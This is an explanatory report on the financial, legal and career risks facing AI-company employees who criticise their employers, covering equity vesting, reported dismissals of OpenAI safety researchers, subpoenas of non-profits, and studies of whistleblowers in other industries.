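Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to Mint, he wrote on X that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wanted AI companies to coordinate more, and suggested that even a temporary pause in making models more capable could be necessary. The post drew more than 125 million views.

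He was two months short of Anthropic's six-month vesting cliff, and he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His warning was about the future, since he had not seen the company compromise safety.

Neither Mills nor Mint gives the size of his grant, so this example of the cost uses an invented one. Suppose a researcher receives $2 million of shares that vest evenly over 48 months, with a six-month cliff. She earns about $41,667 of shares ($2,000,000 ÷ 48) for each month of work, but owns none until she has completed six months.

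| Months completed | Shares she keeps | Shares that lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| 6 | $250,000 | $1,750,000 |
| 12 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 24 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 48 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

Suppose an employee's $2 million in shares vests over four years, with nothing vesting before a six-month cliff. If she leaves after four months, she gives up the $250,000 she could have had by waiting two more months. That is $125,000 for each extra month, three times the normal rate of vesting. The $250,000 is a more useful measure of her loss than the full $2 million, which would take another 44 months to earn, and she can spend those months earning money elsewhere. Leaving is therefore most expensive just before the cliff, and someone who decides in month four that her company is dangerous has a strong financial reason to keep quiet until month six.

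The example assumes a constant share price. Companies normally fix the number of shares when they make the grant, so if the price doubled before the cliff, waiting would be worth $500,000.

The unvested shares never belonged to the researcher, because she accepted a contract under which the first shares were payment for six months' service, and she leaves after four. Leaving with none would still understandably feel like losing something she had earned. One could see unvested shares as deferred pay, and an even schedule would have given her about $167,000 of shares for those four months.

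Coxon was in the same position, so he gave up future income rather than property. He would have lost the same shares if he had resigned to look after a relative or left praising Anthropic. He lost them because of when he left, and could have avoided the loss by waiting until November to say the same things. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already earned his equity, and OpenAI threatened to take it because he wouldn't promise to keep quiet.

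Leaving early can make criticism safer in one respect, because a person who leaves before the vesting cliff has no vested shares for the company to threaten. People who stay longer are likely to know more about the company's failings, but they also have more vested equity. Under terms like OpenAI's old ones, the best-informed leavers would usually have had the most to lose by refusing to sign the exit agreement.

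Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to say less. It isn't very plausible that he stood to gain from damaging one of its competitors, because he criticised OpenAI just as harshly and the pause he suggested would have affected it too.

### Shares that leavers can't sell

A former employee who can't sell their shares keeps a financial interest in a company whose decisions they no longer influence. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Roytburg (*‘I’m just stuck’*, 2026) that he had about $700,000 of shares. He couldn't sell them until OpenAI had gone public and the lockup, a period after a stock-market debut when insiders may not sell, had ended. The shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he was worried about them.

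Ho left to start a company that sells training data to AI developers, and there's no suggestion that OpenAI was punishing him. His position was a normal result of being paid in private shares. He thought OpenAI's value could plausibly halve after its public offering, which would cost him $350,000, but found it implausible that it would double.

Shares like these give former employees some reason to want the company to grow quickly. Suppose a former employee has $1 million of shares she can't sell, and she campaigns for a rule that would delay new models and cut the company's value by a fifth. If the campaign succeeds, she loses $200,000. One interview or article is unlikely to move a valuation approaching a trillion dollars, so the shares don't make ordinary criticism very expensive. They matter more for someone whose campaign might work, or who would find it hard to think clearly about a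 policy that could wipe out their savings.

A private company's control over tender offers adds a second reason for caution. A former employee who expects to need cash next year may avoid criticizing the company because it decides who can sell shares, even if nobody has made a threat. This self-censorship would be almost impossible to measure, because neither side has to write anything down.

Shareholders can clearly resist the financial incentive to stay quiet. Ho publicly argued that frontier companies were overvalued and urged his former colleagues to sell if they were eligible. He couldn't sell his own shares, so his wealth would have fallen if the market had agreed with him. A warning from someone who still holds shares can be more credible than one from someone who has sold, because the shareholder is arguing against their own financial interest.

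Google employees can sell their vested shares on the stock exchange, so Google can't pressure a departing DeepMind researcher by threatening to exclude them from a tender offer. The same is true of Meta. Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff can sell their vested shares this way once their companies have gone public and any lockup has expired. But going public doesn't let employees sell unvested shares or release them from a promise not to criticise the company.

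### What the companies' terms are now

The best evidence about present terms still concerns OpenAI, because former employees leaked its documents. In May 2024 the company promised to leave vested equity alone and to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Those promises did not themselves remove the clauses in its incorporation documents that gave it such wide discretion, and former employees told Vox at the time that this made them nervous. An employee leaving now would need to see the current equity plan to know whether the company still has that discretion.

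The known restriction at Google DeepMind is a permanent ban on criticism, which Andreas Kirsch made public and Google has said it won't enforce against people who leave. A former employee who criticized the company would risk a legal claim rather than the loss of vested shares, as at OpenAI.

Much less is public about Anthropic, Meta's AI teams and xAI, and no set of exit papers comparable to OpenAI's has come out of any of them. Anthropic's six-month cliff is known only from Coxon's account, which doesn't cover what the company asks people to sign when they leave.

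That doesn't show that their terms are generous. OpenAI's provision existed for about five years before the public heard of it, and the agreement barred the people who knew most about it from mentioning it. Someone considering a job at any of these companies should ask for the full equity plan and the standard exit agreement before accepting. They should look for clauses that make vested shares depend on signing a later document, let the company cancel or buy back shares after a dismissal, or let it choose who may sell.

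## What has happened to people who spoke up about AI?

Several people have lost jobs at AI companies soon after raising concerns about safety, security or ethics. In each of the best-known cases, the employer gave a different reason, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which side is right. Other insiders have criticised their companies just as bluntly and kept their jobs. Outside advocates don't have jobs at these companies to lose, but OpenAI has served subpoenas on small non-profits, and police have arrested protesters who blocked its doors.

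### The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 Balesni sought support from colleagues, a board member and a senior executive for an agreement among AI developers to avoid model designs that are harder to oversee. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Wang and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for AI development to slow down.

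They were also outspoken in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. It also quotes one in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the inner workings of Astra, OpenAI's latest model. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, which carried the Wall Street Journal's account, Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation, as the suspected leaker. They asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted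 messaging app. Greenblatt denies being the source.

Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October.

OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes it as finding a "pattern of misconduct". None of these statements identifies the information or anyone who received it.

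All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Each of them describes a different explanation at the time of the firing:

| Researcher | The reason they say OpenAI gave them | What OpenAI has said publicly on the point |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
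| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but its use wasn't the only reason |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | The company had no problem with the access itself |

All three defend their conduct. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the executive's inbox, which she had once needed for work. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

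Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. If the company had no problem with her access to the inbox, it must have objected to something else she did, and it hasn't said what that was.

Because the messages were set to disappear, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether the deleted ones contained secrets. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If he is right that most people there use it, finding it on someone's phone is very weak evidence that they leaked anything.

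There is little dispute that an investigation into a press leak led OpenAI to the phones, which led at least partly to the dismissals. This sequence gives OpenAI some support, because the investigation started with a news story rather than a complaint by one of the three. The company also had good reason to worry about spies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, in a separate case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 13 October and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

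But there is no public evidence that any of the three leaked a secret, or that an executive wanted to get rid of them for their views. Anyone who is sure of either story is probably relying on how much they already trusted OpenAI.

### The open letter and what followed

On 8 October the three posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

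OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi pointed out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

The three say the firings frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that people still at OpenAI were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These accounts are second-hand, from people in a dispute with the company, and no one has surveyed the staff. According to thezvi, current employees made no public comment on the firings in the first days. They may have been afraid, or just cautious about discussing a personnel dispute.

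Still, the dismissals very likely have a chilling effect, and OpenAI's vagueness makes it worse. If the company had said that someone sent a particular file to a particular person, other employees would know what to avoid. Since it hasn't, a nervous employee's safest course is to avoid outside safety groups altogether. This would be true even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals.

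Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the case on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they wanted a promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire employees who share safety information. They also asked for answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", although all three deny sharing anything confidential.

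In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning by current and former employees about a catastrophic loss of control over AI. If the state proves its case, the researchers' worries about safety at OpenAI will look well founded, but that wouldn't show that the company fired them for those worries.

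The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent assessors, but so far it hasn't. On 16 November it announced agreements for Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR to work inside the company. Korbak says he lost his job for talking to METR.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI wasn't giving the assessors the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's plans and that Apollo could ask for more access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

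Apollo's terms set some of the boundaries that the letter asked for. Its staff may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and both sides must keep a record of formal conversations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains that Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Authorised employees now have some assurance that they are allowed to talk. But the rules are much less help to an employee who wants to contradict the company's account, because the company will probably know who talked.

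### Earlier dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to offer AI erotica on ChatGPT and had raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

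Nobody disputes that she objected or that OpenAI fired her. There is no public evidence about the alleged discrimination, and she could have been right about the product and still have treated a colleague badly. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, stress that the firing came within weeks of her objections and that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. OpenAI would also have trouble proving its side in public, because it would have to reveal private details about the colleague involved.

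OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its technology, and had shared it with board members. He had also sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety, which OpenAI treated as a leak. Aschenbrenner said that the document was harmless, that he had removed anything sensitive from it, and that the security memo was the real reason he was fired. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

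Unlike in the October 2026 case, both sides agree here on what the employee did. He sent a document to outsiders. They disagree about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for sending it.

The press heard OpenAI's account of why Leopold Aschenbrenner left before it heard his. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) mentioned him as someone OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. His own account came out in June, when thezvi's *OpenAI #8* welcomed the details, "at least according to Leopold". For weeks, then, the only public explanation for such a person's departure can be that they leaked.

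Later reporting suggests that many others shared his worries about security. Five people told The Indian Express that staff had been raising them since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. This makes his memo look reasonable, but it's much weaker evidence about why he lost his job, because a company can fire someone for breaking a rule even when that person's concerns are justified.

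thezvi suggests that this case may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later one. By Aschenbrenner's account the company told him exactly which act had got him fired, and the explanation made it look worse. An employer that has learned this lesson will say as little as possible next time, whether its reasons are good or bad.

The best-known dispute before ChatGPT was at Google. In late 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She told them she might leave if they didn't meet her conditions, and she sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minorities. Google said it was accepting her resignation, with immediate effect, but Gebru says it fired her. She had not resigned on the spot, so Google at least chose when she left.

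Margaret Mitchell then reportedly used a script to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Proof of retaliation is usually in the company's own records, and an employee who collects it can give the company a legitimate reason to fire them.

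### Insiders who criticised openly and kept their jobs

The day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described his comments as an on-the-record statement by a serving executive. Anthropic did not announce any action against Hubinger.

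The reply is strong evidence that a senior person at Anthropic can say alarming things about the company's work without immediate punishment. But Hubinger faced unusually little risk in saying them. He is hard to replace, he revealed no secrets, and he defended the company's intentions at the same time. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to control its pace. Hubinger's experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a junior employee who accused a named manager of hiding a test result.

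OpenAI also tolerated a good deal of public criticism. Korbak announced his unhappiness with the company while working there, and it didn't fire him at once. Neither his later dismissal nor the delay before it is very strong evidence about whether OpenAI was punishing him for his opinions, because a company can put up with a critic for months and then become less forgiving when it finds a breach.

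Wang counted 1,386 signatures on the petition, including her own, and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. The signers had safety in numbers, as strikers would, unlike someone who is alone in insisting on something in a meeting.

These cases probably make open criticism look safer than it is. Outsiders can easily find a well-known researcher's post and see that he still has his job. They won't hear about an engineer who complained to her manager and then missed a promotion, and she may never find out whether the complaint affected the decision.

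### Subpoenas and arrests

In 2025, OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand documents from its outside critics. In August, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode had three full-time staff and was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about the bill.

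The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional business, received a similar demand. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. At least seven non-profits received subpoenas in all.

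OpenAI's explanation was that Elon Musk was suing to stop the restructuring and might be secretly paying for some of the opposition. Jason Kwon pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and argued that this raised fair questions about who funded the group. Encode and The Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable, since a company in a lawsuit may ask whether its opponent is funding a group that has joined the case. But his explanation doesn't cover why OpenAI wanted Encode's messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's claims. Lawyers often ask for more than they need and expect to bargain, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, though the groups had to deal with the demands whatever the intent.

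Responding to a subpoena may take weeks of the director's time at a group with three employees, while a large company can hand it to its legal department. If an outside lawyer charges $500 an hour and needs 60 hours to review the demand, object to parts of it and negotiate over the rest, the bill would be $30,000, a tenth of the annual budget of a charity that spends $300,000. Johnston said that insurers, to his surprise, also refused The Midas Project liability cover because of the subpoena. A group that publishes criticism of rich companies can hardly risk working without such cover, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it.

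Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He was still at the company months later.

Protesters risk arrest and prosecution. Members of Stop AI, a group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, have repeatedly blocked the entrances to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Police arrested several of them, and prosecutors brought misdemeanour charges. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office, which was representing them, walked on stage during a talk by Altman to serve him with a subpoena as a possible witness.

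The protesters have said they broke minor laws to prevent a much greater harm. The charges are for trespass and obstruction rather than anything they said, and someone who holds a placard on the pavement runs little legal risk. Trespass in California generally carries at most six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and few first offenders get close to that. For a foreign researcher, the arrest itself can be a bigger problem, because US visa applicants have to disclose arrests as well as convictions.

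### Why a single dismissal rarely proves retaliation

Retaliation means punishing someone because they raised a concern, so it depends on the employer's motive, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence about that. Outsiders can learn very little from either side's public statements. A company would say it keeps personnel matters private whether it had fired a critic out of spite or caught a real leaker, and the employee would deny the charge whether innocent or guilty.

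The timing of a firing, which people often cite as a sign of retaliation, is a weaker clue for safety researchers than for other employees, because objecting to things is part of their job. Suppose an engineer raises one serious concern in a year and the company later fires her for something unrelated. The chance that the firing falls within a month of her complaint is about one in twelve, so suspicion is reasonable if it does. A safety researcher who raises a concern every month will always have complained within the past month, whatever the reason for the firing. The January dismissal at OpenAI is somewhere in between, since it isn't publicly known how often the executive had objected to earlier products.

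Another approach is to look for a pattern. Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, wrote after the October firings that the company "has been here many times" and gives vague explanations until people forget. OpenAI's record is a fair reason for suspicion, particularly after the dispute over exit agreements, but even a clear pattern wouldn't settle an individual case. Suppose a company has 200 employees who have criticised it, and it normally fires 2% of its staff each year for misconduct. Without any retaliation, it would fire four of the critics in a typical year. If it fires eight, something is probably wrong, but you couldn't tell from the numbers which four would have lost their jobs anyway.

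The press is also much more likely to cover an AI company's firing of a well-known safety researcher than its firing of a sales manager for forwarding a confidential file. A list of dismissals compiled from the news will therefore greatly overrepresent critics, even if the company treats everyone alike.

It's also possible that neither side's story is right. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped his firing was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If OpenAI's investigators sincerely but wrongly believed that he had leaked something, the dismissal was unjust but not retaliation. In other cases, an employee may really have broken a rule, but the company may have enforced it only because it was tired of her criticism. The question then is whether it would have fired someone who broke the same rule but had never criticised the company.

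OpenAI questioned other employees during the leak investigation. The best evidence would be how it treated any who had disappearing chats with outsiders on their phones but had never complained about safety. If it let one of them off with a warning, that would be a strong sign of retaliation against the three. If it fired everyone it caught doing the same thing, or if nobody else had done anything similar, its account would be much more believable. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated the two employees who, according to the House Democrats' letter, warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

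Documents from the time could settle some narrower points. A message authorising Balesni to speak to Greenblatt would confirm an important part of his defence. The access logs for the executive's inbox would show how often Wang opened it, and her request to IT would show whether she had tried to give up the access. An investigator's note identifying a specific secret and the person who received it would support OpenAI, especially if it predates the decision to dismiss. Emails between executives complaining about the researchers' activism would count against it. OpenAI probably holds most of these records but hasn't published any.

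## What does research on whistleblowers in other fields show?

AI companies have had too few public disputes for anyone to work out how often speaking up ends badly. Other industries have had thousands, and researchers have followed some of the people involved for years. In the main studies, well over half of the whistleblowers suffered punishment or pressure from their employer, and many lost pay or became ill. But nearly all of these studies selected people whose cases became famous, went to court or went wrong, so the risks are almost certainly lower for an ordinary employee who raises a concern with a manager.

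### Thirty famous cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) wanted to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports.

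A study of 30 whistleblowers found retaliation in 57–67% of cases and harm to career prospects in 43–57%. The ranges come from missing data. At least 17 people (57%) suffered retaliation, and the total would be 20 (67%) if the three unclear cases also involved retaliation. The ordinary margin of error for a sample this small is much wider, at about 17 percentage points either way.

Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers studied lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. But in 17–30% of cases, whistleblowing helped the person's career. One person it helped was Erin Brockovich, who had never worked for the company she exposed, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. She received $2.5 million for her part in a case against it and became a clean-water campaigner.

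### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers punish 100 of them. Punishment makes a better news story, so 60 of the 100 punished employees become famous, compared with 40 of the other 900. A researcher who studies the 100 famous cases could describe each one accurately and still conclude that 60% of employees who report wrongdoing are punished, when the true rate is 10%.

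In this example, punishment makes a person 13.5 times as likely to become famous (60% against 4.4%). Nobody knows the real ratio, but even a modest one would make punishment look more common than it is. If 60% of a sample of famous whistleblowers were punished, and punished whistleblowers are twice as likely to become famous, the true rate of punishment among all whistleblowers is 43%. If they are five times as likely, it is 23%.

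Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is biased towards famous cases. They point out that some of their other findings, such as whistleblowers' tendency to go to more independent bodies over time, match studies without this bias. That supports those findings, but it isn't much evidence about the retaliation rate.

The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out anyone who lost their job over a report that nobody acted on, so the true rate could be higher. I expect fame to matter more, but I can't confirm that from the data.

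### Samples drawn from frauds and lawsuits

Researchers can avoid a bias toward famous whistleblowers by starting from the wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, more often than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator (7%). The person the press calls the whistleblower was sometimes not the first to expose the fraud. Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

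Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, report that in 82% of cases with a named employee, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This percentage is based on only 17 people and excludes the 45% of employee cases in which the whistleblower stayed anonymous. If none of the anonymous employees faced these consequences, the rate across all employee cases would be about 45% (0.55 × 0.82).

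For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 people behind 17 successful fraud cases against drug makers. Of the 22 who had worked for the company they accused, 18 said it had pressured them. Some were threatened or given worse sales territories, and others were offered money to keep quiet. Five lost their jobs, and five said the company had stopped them from getting work elsewhere. The four outsiders reported no comparable problems, and none changed jobs after the settlement.

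Dey and her co-authors had a much larger sample. They read the court filings of 897 employees who had complained inside the company before suing under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the US government and keep a share of any money recovered. Of these employees, 37% said the company had fired them, 16% reported harassment and 10% reported threats. Only about 20% reported no retaliation.

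| Study | People counted | Share reporting punishment or pressure | How they came to be in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | 30 whistleblowers | 57–67% | They were on a list of notable cases |
| Dyck and colleagues | 17 named employees | 82% | They exposed a large alleged fraud |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 insiders | 82% | Their lawsuits led to settlements |
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees | About 80% | They sued after complaining internally |

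The court filings show more retaliation than the famous cases. The filings don't depend on fame, but they include only people who sued. An employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem has little reason to sue, and companies in this sample opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. People who sue also have a reason to describe their treatment as retaliation, because the False Claims Act forbids it.

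### What surveys of ordinary employees add

The best way to avoid these problems would be to ask a random sample of workers whether they had ever raised a concern and what happened next. Some surveys come close but measure something else. One published by the New Zealand Ombudsman found that 24% of people had witnessed serious wrongdoing, and that those who didn't feel safe reporting it mainly feared losing their job or retaliation by managers and colleagues. It doesn't show how often these things happen to people who report wrongdoing.

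Another survey, described in The National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face*, found that 72% of employees who experienced retaliation said it began within three weeks of their first report. This figure measures only how quickly retaliation begins when it happens. Neither survey's result can be compared with the 80% in the court filings. The retaliation rate among everyone who raises a concern is very likely below 80%, but these surveys don't show by how much.

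### Reporting inside and outside the company

Most people who raise a concern never take it outside their organisation. *Whistleblowing the inside story*, a report on calls to the advice line of the British charity Public Concern at Work, found that this was true of the vast majority of callers. The studies of fraud and famous cases mostly cover the minority who did go outside.

Even these people usually started by reporting inside their organisation. Of the 22 drug-company insiders, 18 first tried to fix matters internally, and one of them went as far as the chief executive. Half of the famous whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outside body. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) uses 868 cases from a British advice line and treats whistleblowing as a series of attempts, whereas most earlier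 research treated it as a single decision.

This makes it hard to say whether internal or external reporting is riskier. Suppose an employee complains to her manager, loses her job and then goes to a regulator. A study that classes her as an external whistleblower will make going to regulators look dangerous, although her employer punished her for complaining to her manager.

Most of the retaliation that employees described in the court filings was probably a response to their internal complaints, although Dey and colleagues describe the job losses as a cost of informing the authorities. A lawsuit under the False Claims Act stays secret at first so that the government can investigate without the company knowing. Most of the retaliation that employees described when they sued must therefore have come before their employer could have known about the lawsuit.

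Internal reporting can therefore be dangerous at a company that doesn't want to hear the complaint. It can also make later anonymity useless. Some of the drug-company insiders sued in secret, but their earlier complaints had made them the obvious suspects.

Successful internal reports are much harder to find in the data. Prospect's *The true cost of ignoring whistleblowers* (2025) reports that, of 931 whistleblowers from Britain's National Health Service who had contacted the charity Protect since 2017, only eight said their organisation had thanked them. But staff whose managers thanked them and dealt with the problem would have had little reason to call an advice line.

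### Work and pay afterwards

The evidence on later careers is mixed. Dey and colleagues found 89 of their whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, they had been out of work for 1.1 years. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. The rest gave too little information to tell. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost.

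These results may make the outcomes look better than they are. People with a current profile on a networking site are probably doing better than people without one. And a job equal to the one someone had eight years ago may still be a loss, since many of their colleagues will have been promoted.

The researchers also compared 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same companies. They estimated that the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower afterwards, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. But they couldn't see anyone's actual pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This measure misses pay cuts among whistleblowers who didn't move.

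Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, report far heavier losses. They surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018, mostly in the United States and Britain. Of the 60 who gave their earnings before and after speaking up, 40 earned less, nine earned about the same and 11 earned more. Those who spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average. (The report also gives 67% as the average fall in earnings. That is exactly the share of people whose earnings fell, so it may be a mistake.)

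Whistleblowers' expenses also rose. Ten of the 40 people who estimated their legal costs had spent more than £100,000. Total costs, including lost income, averaged £216,987 per person. Only 42% of respondents reported costs above £100,000, so a minority with very large losses pulled the average up.

Blacklisting seems to have been common. Of the 77 people who answered a question about it, 64% said they had seen written proof that their industry had blacklisted them, and 29% said they hadn't been blacklisted.

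The two studies' results differ so much largely because they selected different people. Kenny's survey included only people who had left their role because they spoke up, and the researchers found them through advocacy groups and personal contacts. The survey is good evidence of how bad the consequences can be. The court-based study is a better guide to the typical result for someone who sues, though it probably understates the loss of pay.

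Changing industry is a career setback that appears in both the job histories and the interviews. Of the people on the networking site, 42% had moved to a different industry by their latest job. Only two of the 22 drug-company insiders still worked in pharmaceuticals after their cases ended. Some may have wanted to leave, and people change industries for many other reasons, but it is hard to explain 20 departures out of 22 by ordinary turnover.

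### Health and family

Thirteen of the drug-company whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia and migraines. The cases took 4.9 years on average, and some whistleblowers wore hidden recording devices to meetings with colleagues. In Kenny and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds reported worse mental health and about two-thirds reported worse physical health. Of those who estimated how long they had spent on their disclosure, nearly 40% said more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

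These people described their own health, often years later, and there was no comparison group. Six of the drug-company insiders reported divorces, severe marital strain or other family conflict, but Dey and colleagues found no more divorces among whistleblowers than among their matched colleagues. The public records used in that study couldn't show anxiety or depression, so its finding doesn't weaken the evidence that whistleblowing causes serious stress.

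### Why they did it

At least 26 of the 30 famous whistleblowers (87%) appeared to have a moral motive, and the other four cases were unclear. Few had only one motive. At least a third also seemed to have a grudge, and at least 27% had a financial motive.

The drug-company whistleblowers most often spoke of integrity, followed by public safety and justice. Five feared being blamed if someone else exposed the fraud. All 26 said that the reward hadn't motivated them, though half received between $1 million and $5 million after tax and legal fees. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people may give an interviewer the answer that makes them look best. Employees do seem to expose fraud more often in industries where rewards are more likely.

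Afterwards, the 26 whistleblowers generally felt that the money hadn't been worth the personal toll, but 22 of them still felt that what they had done was important.

These findings don't show that whistleblowers are more moral than colleagues who kept quiet, because the studies didn't examine both groups in the same way. Newcomers may simply notice more wrongdoing. Of the 22 drug-company insiders, 16 learned of the fraud after joining a new company or moving to a new position.

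### How far this applies to AI staff

These studies cover insiders who report wrongdoing. They offer almost no evidence about people who take a lower-paid safety job or, like Jacob Coxon, criticise the industry in public.

The biggest difference is that AI staff often worry about legal conduct. The lawsuits all alleged fraud against the government, and the drug companies eventually paid settlements, which gave their accusers some public vindication. A researcher who says that a lawful training run is reckless may never get that, because the company can keep saying it disagrees with her judgement. But managers may also have less reason to silence her, since an accusation of fraud can cost a company three times what it took from the government.

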